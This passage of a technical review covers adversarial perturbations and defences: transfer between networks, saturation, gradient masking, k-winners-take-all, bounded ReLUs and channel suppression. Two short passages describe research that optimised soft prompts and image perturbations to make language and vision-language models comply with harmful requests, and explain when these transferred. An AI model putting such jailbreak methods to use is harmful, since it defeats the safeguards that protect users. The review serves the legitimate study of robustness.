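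If Q is a random rotation, the hidden perturbation that is most effective against the first network is as likely to harm the attack on the second as to help it. The size of its effect on the second network also shrinks as the representation grows. With H dimensions, it averages about √(2/(πH)) of its effect on the first network, or 3.5% for 512 dimensions.

To test this on real networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 from different random initial weights, all to about 95% accuracy. They then computed universal perturbations, applied either to the pixels or to one of four hidden layers, that made the networks label images from one class as another. The pixel perturbations worked about as well on new networks as on those used to compute them, or slightly less well. The hidden-layer perturbations were as effective as the pixel perturbations on the networks used to compute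 them, but much less effective on new networks. Making the hidden-layer perturbations larger or computing them on more networks did not improve their transfer.

Perturbations in the first hidden layer were a partial exception, as they sometimes transferred. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the representations may not have diverged much at that depth. This transfer is some evidence that the networks' early layers are similar, although it doesn't show which filters they share.

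The perturbation limits ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest is far above the usual ImageNet limit, and such large changes may transfer more easily than subtle ones. The same limit also isn't comparable across layers, because their activations have different scales.

Perturbations to hidden activations can transfer between networks whose representations are similar. Gupta and colleagues optimised "soft prompts", sequences of artificial word representations placed before the user's text, to make language models comply with harmful requests. These prompts mostly failed on independently trained models, whose representations had an average cosine similarity below 0.05. They transferred consistently between fine-tuned versions of one Llama 3 model, where the similarity was above 0.9. A second similarity measure, which ignores rotations, was less informative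 because it gave some independently trained pairs a score of 0.99.

Perturbations made with GD-UAP, dispersion reduction or FIA can transfer between networks without the attacker matching the surrogate's channels to the target's. These methods use the surrogate's hidden activations to decide how to change the image's pixels, and the target network then computes its own activations from the changed image. If the surrogate has a stripe detector in channel 12 and the target has one in channel 300, adding stripes to the image will excite both.

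The surrogate's internal arrangement can still affect which pixel perturbation the search finds. Rescaling a channel, as in the cat-and-dog example, changes how much it contributes to an activation norm, so GD-UAP could produce a different pattern even though the network's outputs stay the same. Gupta and colleagues' two networks compute the same function, so any such pattern would still affect both equally. Real networks compute different functions, so an objective on hidden activations helps transfer only if it leads the search to image changes that the target also responds to.

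### Adversarially trained surrogates

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that adversarially trained networks can be better surrogates than ordinary ones. They adversarially trained 36 ImageNet classifiers with a perturbation limit of 2. They used standard and adversarially trained versions of four small architectures as surrogates to attack eight larger networks of each kind. The attack had a perturbation limit of 16 and used gradients accumulated between a black image and the photograph to determine the pixel changes. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked images, where lower accuracy means stronger transfer.

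| Surrogate | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Switching to an adversarially trained surrogate lowers accuracy by 35 percentage points for adversarially trained targets but by only six for standard ones. The perturbation limit of 16 is eight times the one used in training. None of the adversarially trained networks kept more than 12.8% accuracy under direct projected gradient descent with a limit of 5, so the test is better evidence about transfer between weakly protected networks than about the failure of a defence within its intended range.

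Awad and colleagues think adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same meaningful parts of an image. For a picture of an ostrich, an attribution map of an adversarially trained DenseNet121 showed that the most influential pixels were on the head, body and legs. The standard version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. This explanation fits the overfitting argument, since a robust surrogate has fewer features that only it uses and that an attack could exploit. But a few attribution maps don't test the explanation, they only illustrate it, and the two kinds of training could differ in other ways that affect transfer.

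The finding also makes it less likely that a good surrogate is just a network whose neurons are easy to over-activate. In the sensitivity experiments, adversarial training made VGG-16's neuron activations change much less under attack. If that also happened in these ImageNet networks, the surrogates with steadier activations produced the more transferable perturbations. This is an inference, because Awad and colleagues didn't measure activations.

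### When transfer is weak

The weakest transfer in Awad and colleagues' table is from standard surrogates to adversarially trained targets. Transfer also depends on how similar the architectures are. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the label attack MIM succeeded 90.6% of the time from ResNet-152 to ResNet50, but only 29.7% of the time from Inception-v3 to ResNet-152. Awad and colleagues also found strong transfer between closely related networks, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201, even without adversarial training.

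Earlier studies found that perturbed images designed to make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests rarely worked on other models. Many of these models use an adapter to convert an image network's output into a form that a language model can process. Gupta and colleagues found that no two of the models they compared had similar representations just after this adapter. When they optimised perturbations at that point, using only the language model that follows, the perturbations did transfer. They conclude that images behave more like hidden representations than like inputs in these systems. This preserves their distinction between the two kinds of attack but makes it harder to apply in advance, since an attacker would have to compare the models' representations to know which kind an image belongs to.

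Shared filters and feature arrangements can't by themselves explain why perturbations transfer better in one direction between two networks than in the other, because that similarity is the same in both directions. MIM perturbations computed on VGG-16 fooled Inception-v3 80.3% of the time, while those computed on Inception-v3 fooled VGG-16 only 38.6% of the time. FIA narrowed the gap, with rates of 95.7% and 71.4%. Some networks therefore seem to produce more general perturbations than others, or to be easier to fool.

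## Saturated neurons as a protection against attack

A perturbation can spread through a network only if neurons respond to it. A network made up mostly of saturated neurons might therefore be hard to attack. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017) trained networks to saturate in this way and reported that most attacks on them failed. Within weeks, *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Brendel and Bethge, 2017) traced the failure of these attacks to rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

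### The saturation penalty

Nayebi and Ganguli took the idea from dendrites, the branches through which a biological neuron receives its inputs. Signals can add up along a dendrite, much as an artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs. But dendrites also contain active ion channels, which make parts of the branch behave like switches that are either far below or far above their threshold. As a result, only tens or hundreds of inputs can add up linearly. If networks are vulnerable because they sum many small changes, as Goodfellow and his co-authors argued, such switches should protect them.

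Nayebi and Ganguli didn't model dendrites. They added a penalty to the training loss instead:

λ Σₗ Σᵢ φ_c(uᵢˡ)

Here uᵢˡ is the pre-activation of neuron i in layer l, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and φ_c measures how far the neuron is from a flat part of its activation function. A ReLU is flat below zero, so φ_c(u) = max(0, u). A sigmoid is never completely flat, so φ_c is its slope, a(1 − a). The penalty covered every layer, including the class scores, and λ rose gradually from zero during training.

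For a ReLU, the penalty equals the activation, so it discourages firing. A saturated ReLU outputs zero, while a saturated sigmoid neuron can output a value close to either 0 or 1.

The table gives accuracy on MNIST digits before and after an attack with the fast gradient sign method, which could change each pixel by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first two networks are fully connected.

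| Training | Sigmoid: clean / attacked | ReLU: clean / attacked | Convolutional: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% / 0% | 98.1% / 0.4% | 99.4% / 5.6% |
| Adversarial | 92.3% / 81.7% | 92.3% / 91.0% | 99.3% / 83.8% |
| Saturated | 97.0% / 94.4% | 95.2% / 94.6% | 99.3% / 98.5% |

The saturated networks outperformed the adversarially trained ones without training on any adversarially altered digits. They also withstood iterative attacks. In one case, Nayebi and Ganguli ran an attack for 30 million steps without getting the network to label a 3 as a 7.

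They attributed this to the shape of the function the network had learned. As they gradually blended an image of one digit into an image of another, the saturated network's output stayed almost constant and then switched abruptly. At the switch, only one singular value of the Jacobian became large, whereas several did in an ordinary network.

The attack's failure after 30 million steps looks more like a fault in the attack than a strength of the network. As described, the iterative attack had no limit on perturbation size, so it could have turned the 3 into a perfect 7.

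### Attacks that added no perturbation

Brendel and Bethge trained their own three-layer networks with the same penalty and got similar results. They then found that 98.2% of the gradient's elements in the saturated sigmoid network were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every element was zero. The fast gradient sign method leaves a pixel unchanged when its gradient is zero, so it did not alter these images at all. It succeeded on 62% of the remaining images.

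Brendel and Bethge obtained a usable gradient by making the sigmoids less steep. They computed the perturbation on this softened copy of the network and tried it on the original saturated one. In the ReLU network, the problem was the softmax, which converts class scores into probabilities, so they scaled down those scores. The table shows their accuracy figures.

| Network | Clean images | Ordinary attack | Stabilised attack |
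|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary training | 98% | 2.5% | – |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, ordinary training | 98.7% | 0.2% | – |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

Brendel and Bethge also varied the steepness of the sigmoids in the copy. Below a thousandth of the original steepness, the attack was highly successful. Above that, zeros began to appear in the gradient, and the success rate fell as they became more common. This is good evidence that the zeros caused the attack to fail. A factor of 1,000 seems too large to call modest, as Brendel and Bethge do, but the size of the softening doesn't affect the conclusion because the perturbed images still fooled the unmodified network.

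Nayebi and Ganguli had a second argument that doesn't depend on gradients. Saturated networks have many weights near zero and a few very large ones. They calculated that in a linear classifier with weights like these, the smallest successful perturbation could be up to 300% larger relative to the input. However, Brendel and Bethge's saturated networks had a similar spread of weights, and the stabilised attack still fooled them on more than 90% of digits.

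In the ReLU network, the penalty discouraged neurons from firing during training, yet the network was almost as easy to fool as an ordinary one. Low activations on clean images therefore give little protection. But the penalty doesn't limit how strongly a neuron can fire under attack, and Brendel and Bethge didn't report whether the attacked digits activated silent neurons.

They didn't have the original source code, so they couldn't be certain that the same attack would fool Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks. The original paper predates the comment, so it doesn't address it.

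### A small slope and a distant boundary

A single sigmoid neuron is enough to show what went wrong. Suppose it has one input x, between 0 and 1, and we read its output as "yes" when its activation is above 0.5. The table compares three such neurons at x = 0.7.

| | Gentle neuron | Steep neuron | Neuron with a distant boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | 5(x − 0.5) | 100(x − 0.5) | 5(x − 0.2) |
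| Pre-activation at x = 0.7 | 1 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Activation | 0.73 | 0.999999998 | 0.92 |
| Change in activation per unit of x | 0.98 | 0.0000002 | 0.35 |
| Distance to the decision boundary | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The steep neuron is the gentle one with its weight and bias multiplied by 20. Its slope at x = 0.7 is almost five million times smaller, but the two neurons give the same answer for every x. An attacker who can change x by 0.25 can fool both but not the third neuron, even though the third neuron's slope is far larger than the steep neuron's.

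Rounding then hides the steep neuron's weakness. The standard 32-bit format has no number between about 0.99999994 and 1, so the computer stores the activation as exactly 1. The computed slope is then 100 × 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, and the attack leaves the input unchanged. Dividing the pre-activation by 20 turns the steep neuron back into the gentle one, and the attacker can use its slope of 0.98 to choose which way to change the input.

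Multiplying the weights makes the neuron less sensitive far from the boundary and more sensitive near it. As x falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the steep neuron's activation drops from 0.993 to 0.007. Nayebi and Ganguli saw the same pattern in their networks, with long flat stretches and abrupt switches. Training with the penalty may do more than enlarge the weights, so a network like this could still have boundaries far from the original image, but we can't tell from the slope at that image.

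### Gradient masking and how to test for it

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can deprive an attack of useful gradients:

- The gradient is missing or wrong, because the defence includes an operation with no derivative or a numerically unstable one.
- The gradient is random, because the defence makes random changes to the input or the network.
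- The gradient vanishes or explodes, because the computation is extremely deep.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on one of these effects, and they broke six of those completely and one partially. Adversarial training, one of the other two, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 0.031 (about 8/255).

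Their remedy for a missing gradient is to run the image through the real network but replace the troublesome operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. They also list five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no size limit fails on some images.
- Random search finds harmful perturbations that a gradient attack misses.
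- Raising the size limit doesn't raise the success rate.

The first two signs are suspicious because an iterative white-box attacker can do everything the weaker attacker can, and more. The third sign is the one that appears in Nayebi and Ganguli's experiments.

A defence can still mask gradients without showing any of the signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the list of signs as a conclusive test. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, replace it with six automatic checks on the attack itself. One flags any gradient with a norm of zero, which would have exposed the problem in Brendel and Bethge's networks. Another flags a loss that changes by 10% or more on average after very small random changes to the image. Pintor and colleagues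 caution that even when an attack passes all six checks, a better one may exist.

Some checks miss particular kinds of masking. *DRIFT* (2025) compares the computed slope with the change in loss when the image moves a small distance each way. The steep neuron would pass this test, because moving x from 0.7 to 0.69 or 0.71 leaves the rounded activation at 1, so both methods give a slope of zero. *DRIFT* covers this case by also reporting the size of the gradients, which had a median of 1.67. *Keep It Real* (2025) instead substituted random noise for the gradient of an image-compression defence and got comparable attack results, a sign that the real gradient had carried little information.

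Masking can also arise without any defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary classifiers to tell filled ballot bubbles from empty ones. With a ResNet-20 trained on clear examples, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step of projected gradient descent for all 1,000 bubbles. The task was so easy that the network's confidence in the correct answer rounded to 1. For the usual loss, the gradient with respect to the class scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, which here is (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0). Mahmood and colleagues restored the gradient by using a different loss, computed from the scores before the softmax.

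### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to destroy the gradient by replacing the ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. Typically, k is 10% or 20% of the layer. Unlike a saturated neuron, whose output is flat, this function is discontinuous.

For example, suppose four neurons have pre-activations of 5, 3.01, 3.00 and 1, and k = 2. The first two pass on their values and the others output zero, so a neuron in the next layer with weights of 0, 1, −1 and 0 receives an input of 3.01. If a perturbation raises the third value by 0.02, to 3.02, the third neuron replaces the second among the winners, and the next neuron's input changes by 6.03, to −3.02. With ReLUs, all four neurons would pass on their values, and the input would only fall from 0.01 to −0.01.

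Xiao and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, even a small change to the input will probably change the set of winners. The gradient at an image therefore indicates little about what happens a short distance away. They expected smooth approximations to fail too, because the errors would accumulate from layer to layer. They argue that training still works because changing the weights causes far fewer jumps than changing the input.

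Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke this defence along with twelve others. They first ran projected gradient descent for 400 steps, which seemed to find successful perturbations by chance. They then plotted the loss close to an image and found that it stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed constant again, all within changes of 0.1% to the input.

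Their final attack estimated the average slope over a wider area, ignoring the fine detail, by using 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255. The table compares results on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18, with attack perturbations limited to about 8/255. The k-winners networks keep 10% of the activations in each layer.

| Training and activation function | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' tests | Accuracy under Tramèr and colleagues' attack |
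|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ReLU | 92.9% | 0% | – |
| Ordinary, k-winners | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | – |
| Adversarial, k-winners | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

The last row is the most damaging result for k-winners-take-all, which appears to have removed the real robustness that adversarial training gives with ReLUs. Adversarial training depends on an attack that can find harmful perturbations. If the activation function prevents the attack from finding them, the network trains on weak examples and never learns to resist strong attacks.

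Xiao and colleagues checked for one warning sign, black-box attacks doing better than white-box ones, and found that they did worse. But the only black-box attacks they tested were transferred from other networks. Tramèr and colleagues point out that transfer can fail simply because the surrogate is too different from the target. An attack that queries the target directly would have been a fairer test.

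The defence also does nothing to limit over-activation. The strongest neurons in a layer pass on their values in full, however large they are.

### And/or neurons

Fontana (2021), in *AND/OR TRADE-OFF IN ARTIFICIAL NEURONS*, accepts that Brendel and Bethge broke the original defence but tries to preserve the idea behind it. He argues that saturation protects a neuron only if its weights are small in total. With large weights, a perturbation can move the neuron from one flat end of the sigmoid to the other, as it does with the steep neuron.

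Fontana also distinguishes neurons by how many combinations of inputs activate them. A neuron with two inputs and a pre-activation of x + y − 0.9 behaves like a logical OR, because either input can switch it on. With x + y − 1.8, it behaves like an AND, because both inputs must be on. If a neuron has five equally weighted inputs and needs any three to activate, ten different sets of three can switch it on, but if it needs all five, only one set can. Fontana suspects that networks with many OR-like neurons are vulnerable because small changes to many inputs can easily switch them on.

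His method makes each neuron's positive weights sum to 1 and keeps the total size of the negative weights at or below 1. It passes inputs through a sigmoid that favours high values, and it rewards neurons whose inputs tend to be active together. Finally, it rewards saturation, measured as the average of

tanh(2|a − 0.5|)

where a is the activation. This measure is zero at a = 0.5 and reaches its maximum of 0.76 when a is 0 or 1. Because the method fixes the total weight, a neuron can't reach the flat ends just by multiplying all its weights by 20.

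The table shows accuracy on MNIST for a fully connected network.

| Perturbation limit | Ordinary training, fast gradient sign | Fontana's method, fast gradient sign | Fontana's method, projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.4% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 0.10 | 29.4% | 89.1% | 88.2% |
| 0.20 | 1.5% | 81.3% | 77.4% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 71.4% | 56.9% |

These results look more reliable than the earlier ones because the iterative attack succeeds more often than the one-step attack, and both succeed more often as the limit rises. But Fontana didn't test an adaptive attack or one with no size limit, and MNIST is an easy dataset. At a limit of 0.25, his network's accuracy under the fast gradient sign method was 76.9%, below the 81.7% that Nayebi and Ganguli reported for an adversarially trained sigmoid network.

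Even if the robustness is real, saturation may not be responsible. Fontana didn't test the method without the saturation term, and the limit on the weights could explain much of the improvement. For perturbations of up to 0.2, this limit prevents any pre-activation in the first layer from changing by more than 0.4.

### What is left of the claim

Nayebi and Ganguli's claim that saturation alone can outperform adversarial training now has little support. In Brendel and Bethge's tests, the saturated ReLU network kept 8.4% accuracy under the stabilised attack, but that attack took only one step, and an iterative version might well have eliminated the remaining accuracy.

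Flat regions may still help a little in a network that is already robust. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds a flat zone around each channel's mean in adversarially trained networks, just before the activation function. If a pre-activation lies within a set number of standard deviations of the mean, the network replaces it with the mean; otherwise, it leaves it unchanged. The idea is to remove small variations that carry little information about the image but that an attacker can exploit. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, from 73.71% to 75.28%. On ImageNet, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 59.56% to 62.12%, with almost no loss on clean images.

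Amini and colleagues add the flat zones only after training, because the zones would block the gradients that training needs. This order avoids the damage that k-winners-take-all did to adversarial training. The zones could still mask gradients during testing, however, and masking could explain a gain as small as two or three points. A stricter test would use an attack that ignores the zones when computing the gradient.

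*Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) gives saturation a more limited role. It studies networks constrained so that certain internal values never fall when their inputs rise. If a neuron in such a network is on a flat part of its activation function, it stays there under any perturbation that only increases those inputs. This is a stronger property than a small slope at one point, because it holds for increases of any size. But it offers no protection against decreases, and other neurons can still become active. The paper suggests, as an intuition and not a guarantee, that saturation could weaken attacks that use gradients to choose changes to a text. Testing with an attack that doesn't use gradients would show whether saturation does more than mask them.

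## Defences that cap, suppress or repair activations

Keeping a network's neurons saturated is a drastic way to stop a perturbation from spreading. Milder defences let the neurons respond but limit how strongly they fire, or return disturbed activations to roughly their normal values. Each of these defences is also a test of whether over-activation causes the wrong answer, provided the attacker knows about the defence.

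Researchers have mostly tested bounded ReLUs and channel suppression against perturbations computed separately for each image. They have mostly tested norm clipping, feature regeneration and Democratic Training against universal perturbations or patches. These attacks should be easier to defend against by limiting activations, because they leave clearer traces in activation statistics.

### Bounded ReLUs

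The simplest limit is a ceiling on every neuron. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the ReLU with a bounded version:

f(u) = min(max(u, 0), t)

With a ceiling of t = 1, a neuron whose pre-activation rises from 0.7 to 7 outputs 1 instead of 7. Zantedeschi and colleagues reasoned that a ceiling would stop a disturbance growing from layer to layer. If t is too low, too little of the image's signal gets through, and if it is too high, the function behaves like an ordinary ReLU. They combined the ceiling with Gaussian noise added to the training images, and report that the defended networks perform as well as before on clean images.

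The case for bounded ReLUs also includes a mathematical argument. The product bound for ReLU networks depends on the learned weights. With bounded ReLUs, the output can't change by more than t‖1‖ whatever the weights are, where t is the cap on each activation and 1 is a vector of ones. For ten outputs and t = 1, this limit is √10, or about 3.16. But moving the whole output from one class to another, from (1, 0, 0, …) to (0, 1, 0, …), changes it by only √2, or about 1.41, so the limit doesn't rule out any misclassification. The limit also doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation, so it would hold even if the image were replaced with a different one.

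Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, rebuilt the defence from its description and attacked it with an existing method, without adapting it. For each image x and a randomly chosen wrong label, the attack looks for the x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(highest other score − target's score, 0)

The first term keeps the change small, and the second reaches zero when the target label has the highest score. A search over c sets their balance. The attack has no size limit and succeeded every time, so the table gives the mean Euclidean size of the perturbation it needed for the first 1,000 test images.

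| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded ReLUs | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian noise in training | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Both | 2.58 | 0.67 |

Used alone, the ceiling on activations forces the attacker to make the perturbation 4% or 5% larger. When the network is also trained on noisy images, the ceiling adds almost nothing on CIFAR-10 and slightly weakens the defence on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner found the perturbed images no easier to spot than those made for an undefended network, although Zantedeschi and colleagues had expected the defence to make attacks visible.

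Attacks on single images don't need activations above 1, but they may still rely on over-activation. A neuron that normally outputs 0.05 can fire 20 times as strongly without exceeding a ceiling of 1. A fairer test would give each channel its own ceiling, based on its range for clean images.

### Which channels fire under attack

A uniform ceiling also applies the same limit to every channel, whatever that channel contributes to the answer. Before designing their defence in *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined these contributions in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. (This Yan is not the co-author of IntriUAP.) The network's last hidden layer has 512 channels, and each class score is a weighted sum of the channels' averages, so they could sort the channels by their weight for the correct class. Channels with a positive weight ("positively relevant") support the class, and those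 with a negative weight ("negatively relevant") count against it. For each channel they recorded the mean activation and how often it was active, meaning above 1% of the largest channel's value.

In the normally trained network, clean images activated the supporting channels strongly and often. When the images were attacked with projected gradient descent, the opposing channels became much more active. Yan (2022) adds in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms*, that attacked images under-activate the supporting channels.

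Adversarial training brought activations on attacked images closer to those on clean images by strengthening the supporting channels and weakening the opposing ones. However, around 150 of the opposing channels still fired much more on attacked images than on clean ones. The network correctly classified 69.0% of attacked cars but only 16.7% of attacked cats. For cars, the most active channels were usually those with the largest weights, while for cats they were only moderately relevant.

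These measurements are not fully independent of the error. In the last hidden layer, the correct class's score changes by Σ wᵢΔaᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of channel i and Δaᵢ is the change in its activation. An attack that lowers this score must lower the activation of some supporting channels, raise that of some opposing ones, or both. Over-activated opposing channels therefore show little more than that the attack worked. Over-activation in an earlier layer would be more informative, because no such formula connects those activations to the score.

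*Fight Perturbations with Perturbations* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. It estimates each neuron's influence by multiplying its activation by its gradient, and compares 500 clean images with attacked versions. Several kinds of attack reduced the influence of the most influential neurons and increased that of the least influential. Any large disturbance would cause some of this, because neurons selected for extreme values tend to move towards the middle when conditions change.

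### Suppressing channels: CAS and CIFS

Bai and colleagues introduced a defence called channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS) in 2021. According to Yan and colleagues, Bai's group found that attacked images activate a layer's channels more uniformly than clean images do, and that adversarial training reduces this difference but leaves some channels over-activated. CAS attaches an extra classifier to a hidden layer and uses it to reweight the channels by importance. Yan and colleagues object that nobody had shown that the channels CAS suppresses are the over-activated ones.

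Their own method, channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS), ties the suppression directly to relevance:

1. A small "probe" network reads the hidden layer and makes a provisional prediction.
2. The program computes how much the sum of the probe's two highest class scores would change per unit change in each channel. This is the channel's relevance.
3. A fixed function turns each relevance into a multiplier of zero or more.
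4. The network multiplies every channel by its multiplier and passes the result to the next layer.

The function that converts relevances into multipliers determines what the method tests. Suppose three channels have relevances of 2, 0.5 and −1. A steep sigmoid gives multipliers of about 1, 0.99 and 0.00005, so it switches off the opposing channel and leaves the others almost unchanged. A softmax gives 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04, so it also makes the network depend more on the most relevant channel.

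The comparison used only adversarially trained networks. Against 20 steps of projected gradient descent with a perturbation limit of 8/255, accuracy was 46.6% without CIFS, 49.9% with its sigmoid version and 51.2% with its softmax version. Switching off the opposing channels therefore added about three percentage points, and ranking the others added about one more.

An adaptive attacker can target the probes, either alone or together with the final output. Yan and colleagues tried nine versions of this attack and kept the most damaging one. The table shows ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 for a 100-step attack and two of the attacks in AutoAttack.

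| Defence | Clean images | Attack on the final answer | Strongest adaptive attack | AutoAttack (two attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.6% | 44.7% | – | 44.0% |
| With CAS | 86.7% | 88.2% | 43.2% | 42.7% |
| With CIFS | 83.9% | 49.9% | 48.7% | 46.2% |

In the third column, CAS classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones, which is a sign that the attack was failing for reasons unrelated to robustness. When the attack targeted the classifier in the first CAS layer, accuracy fell to 43.2%, slightly below adversarial training without suppression. An attack on only the second CAS layer left accuracy at 87.7%, so an evaluator who chose the wrong hidden layer would have missed the problem. The apparent benefit of CAS therefore came from gradient masking. The same pattern appeared on SVHN, where the strongest attack left 43.8% accuracy with CAS and 45.8% without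 it.

CIFS holds up better, but its advantage is inconsistent. Adversarially trained networks often become less robust late in training because they overfit to the attacks used in training, and the results above come from the end of training. When Yan and colleagues compared each ResNet-18 at its most robust point instead, CIFS led by only 49.8% to 49.5%. On a larger network, a WideResNet, it trailed by 52.0% to 54.2%. They suggest that CIFS limits overfitting by switching off redundant channels, which would explain why its benefit appears mainly at the end of training. Adding CIFS to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, lowered accuracy under attack from 48.8% to 43.7%.

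One of their smaller experiments shows the mechanism more directly. They attacked only the probes, so that the multipliers would favour the wrong channels. When the relevances came from the probe's top class alone, the probes and the complete network were each right on 47.2% of images, so a fooled probe meant a wrong answer. When the relevances came from the top two classes, the probes were right on 48.7% of images and the complete network on 55.0%. Adjusting the channels therefore seems to have helped later layers recover the correct label from a layer that the attack had already disturbed, but only for about 6% of images.

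Chen and colleagues repair activations by changing the input image. Their method, neuron-level inverse perturbation, uses clean images to prepare small image changes that strengthen the five most influential neurons in a layer and weaken the five least influential, then adds the best-matching change to each new image. (The printed formula would do the reverse, so the program presumably uses the opposite sign.) On CIFAR-10, the method restored the correct label on about 98% of successfully attacked images for an AlexNet, averaged over many attacks, and raised clean accuracy from 91.2% to 92.6%. Those attacks targeted the undefended network, so the 98% isn't comparable with the results for CIFS under adaptive attacks.

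### Clipping large feature vectors

A patch can do something that a faint perturbation can't, which is to put a very strong signal in one part of the image. At each position in a convolutional layer, the activations of all the channels form a list called a feature vector. Yu and colleagues found in 2021 that universal adversarial patches usually produce deep feature vectors with very large norms, and they proposed inserting a layer that clips them. In its simplest form, clipping replaces a feature vector f with

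f · min(1, τ/‖f‖)

where τ is the largest norm allowed. A vector below the limit passes through unchanged, and a longer one shrinks to length τ but keeps its direction.

Suppose the last convolutional layer has four positions and two channels, one for "ship" and one for "toaster". Each class score is the average of its channel over the four positions, and τ is 4.

| | Feature vector at position 1 | Feature vectors at positions 2 to 4 | Ship score | Toaster score |
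|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Patch at position 1 | (0, 20) | (3, 1) | 2.25 | 5.75 |
| Same patch, after clipping | (0, 4) | (3, 1) | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Full-image perturbation | (1.5, 2.5) | (1.5, 2.5) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Same perturbation, after clipping | (1.5, 2.5) | (1.5, 2.5) | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The patch changes the label to "toaster" by driving the toaster channel to 20, and clipping restores the correct label. The full-image perturbation moves a little activation from one channel to the other at every position. Its feature vectors have a norm of 2.9, below the clean image's 3.2, so clipping doesn't change them. A stricter limit of τ = 1 wouldn't help either, because it would shrink every vector by the same factor and "toaster" would still have the highest score.

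Clipping forces the attacker to cover more of the image, but it doesn't stop every patch. Even in this example, a larger patch that affected two positions could produce (0, 4) at both, exactly at the limit, and "toaster" would win by 2.5 to 1.5.

Sun and colleagues tested norm clipping on targeted universal perturbations spread over the whole image, an attack it wasn't designed for. Averaged over seven networks, clipping reduced the share of images given the target label from 79.4% to 55.9%. Accuracy on attacked images rose only from 12.6% to 15.0%, so most of the images that escaped the target label seem to have received another wrong one. Clean accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points. A later version by the same group, which rescales large norms at several depths, did no better against the attack (62.3% given the target label, 14.9% accuracy) but reduced clean accuracy by only 1.3 points.

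This is probably the cleanest test of firing strength among these defences, because clipping lowers the strength of a feature vector but keeps the pattern across its channels. The result is mostly negative for full-image perturbations, which agrees with HyperNeuron's results for the last block, where only patches were easy to detect. The retest didn't include separate clipping limits for each channel, or limits in the middle layers, where HyperNeuron did detect full-image perturbations, so a better-placed limit might still work.

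### Regenerating the most disturbed channels

A defence can try to repair only the channels that a universal perturbation disturbs most, rather than limit all activations. In *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, Borkar, Heide and Karam identify these channels by ranking filters by the sum of their absolute weights. By the single-neuron formula, this sum limits how much a perturbation can change a filter's channel. In the first layers of CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, the ranking agreed well with the largest disturbances they observed.

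They then tested whether the attack depends on the disturbed channels. They took 1,000 ImageNet images with a universal perturbation and removed the disturbance from the top-ranked half of the first-layer filters.

| Network | Clean images | Attacked images | Attacked, with half the filters restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 58% | 10% | 56% |
| GoogLeNet | 70% | 25% | 68% |
| VGG-16 | 69% | 25% | 67% |

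The restoration recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, so the perturbation works mainly through the filters with large weights. However, these filters probably also carry much of the image's own signal, and half of a layer is a lot to restore. Like Coppola and Lee's swaps, the restoration can't separate increases in firing from other changes.

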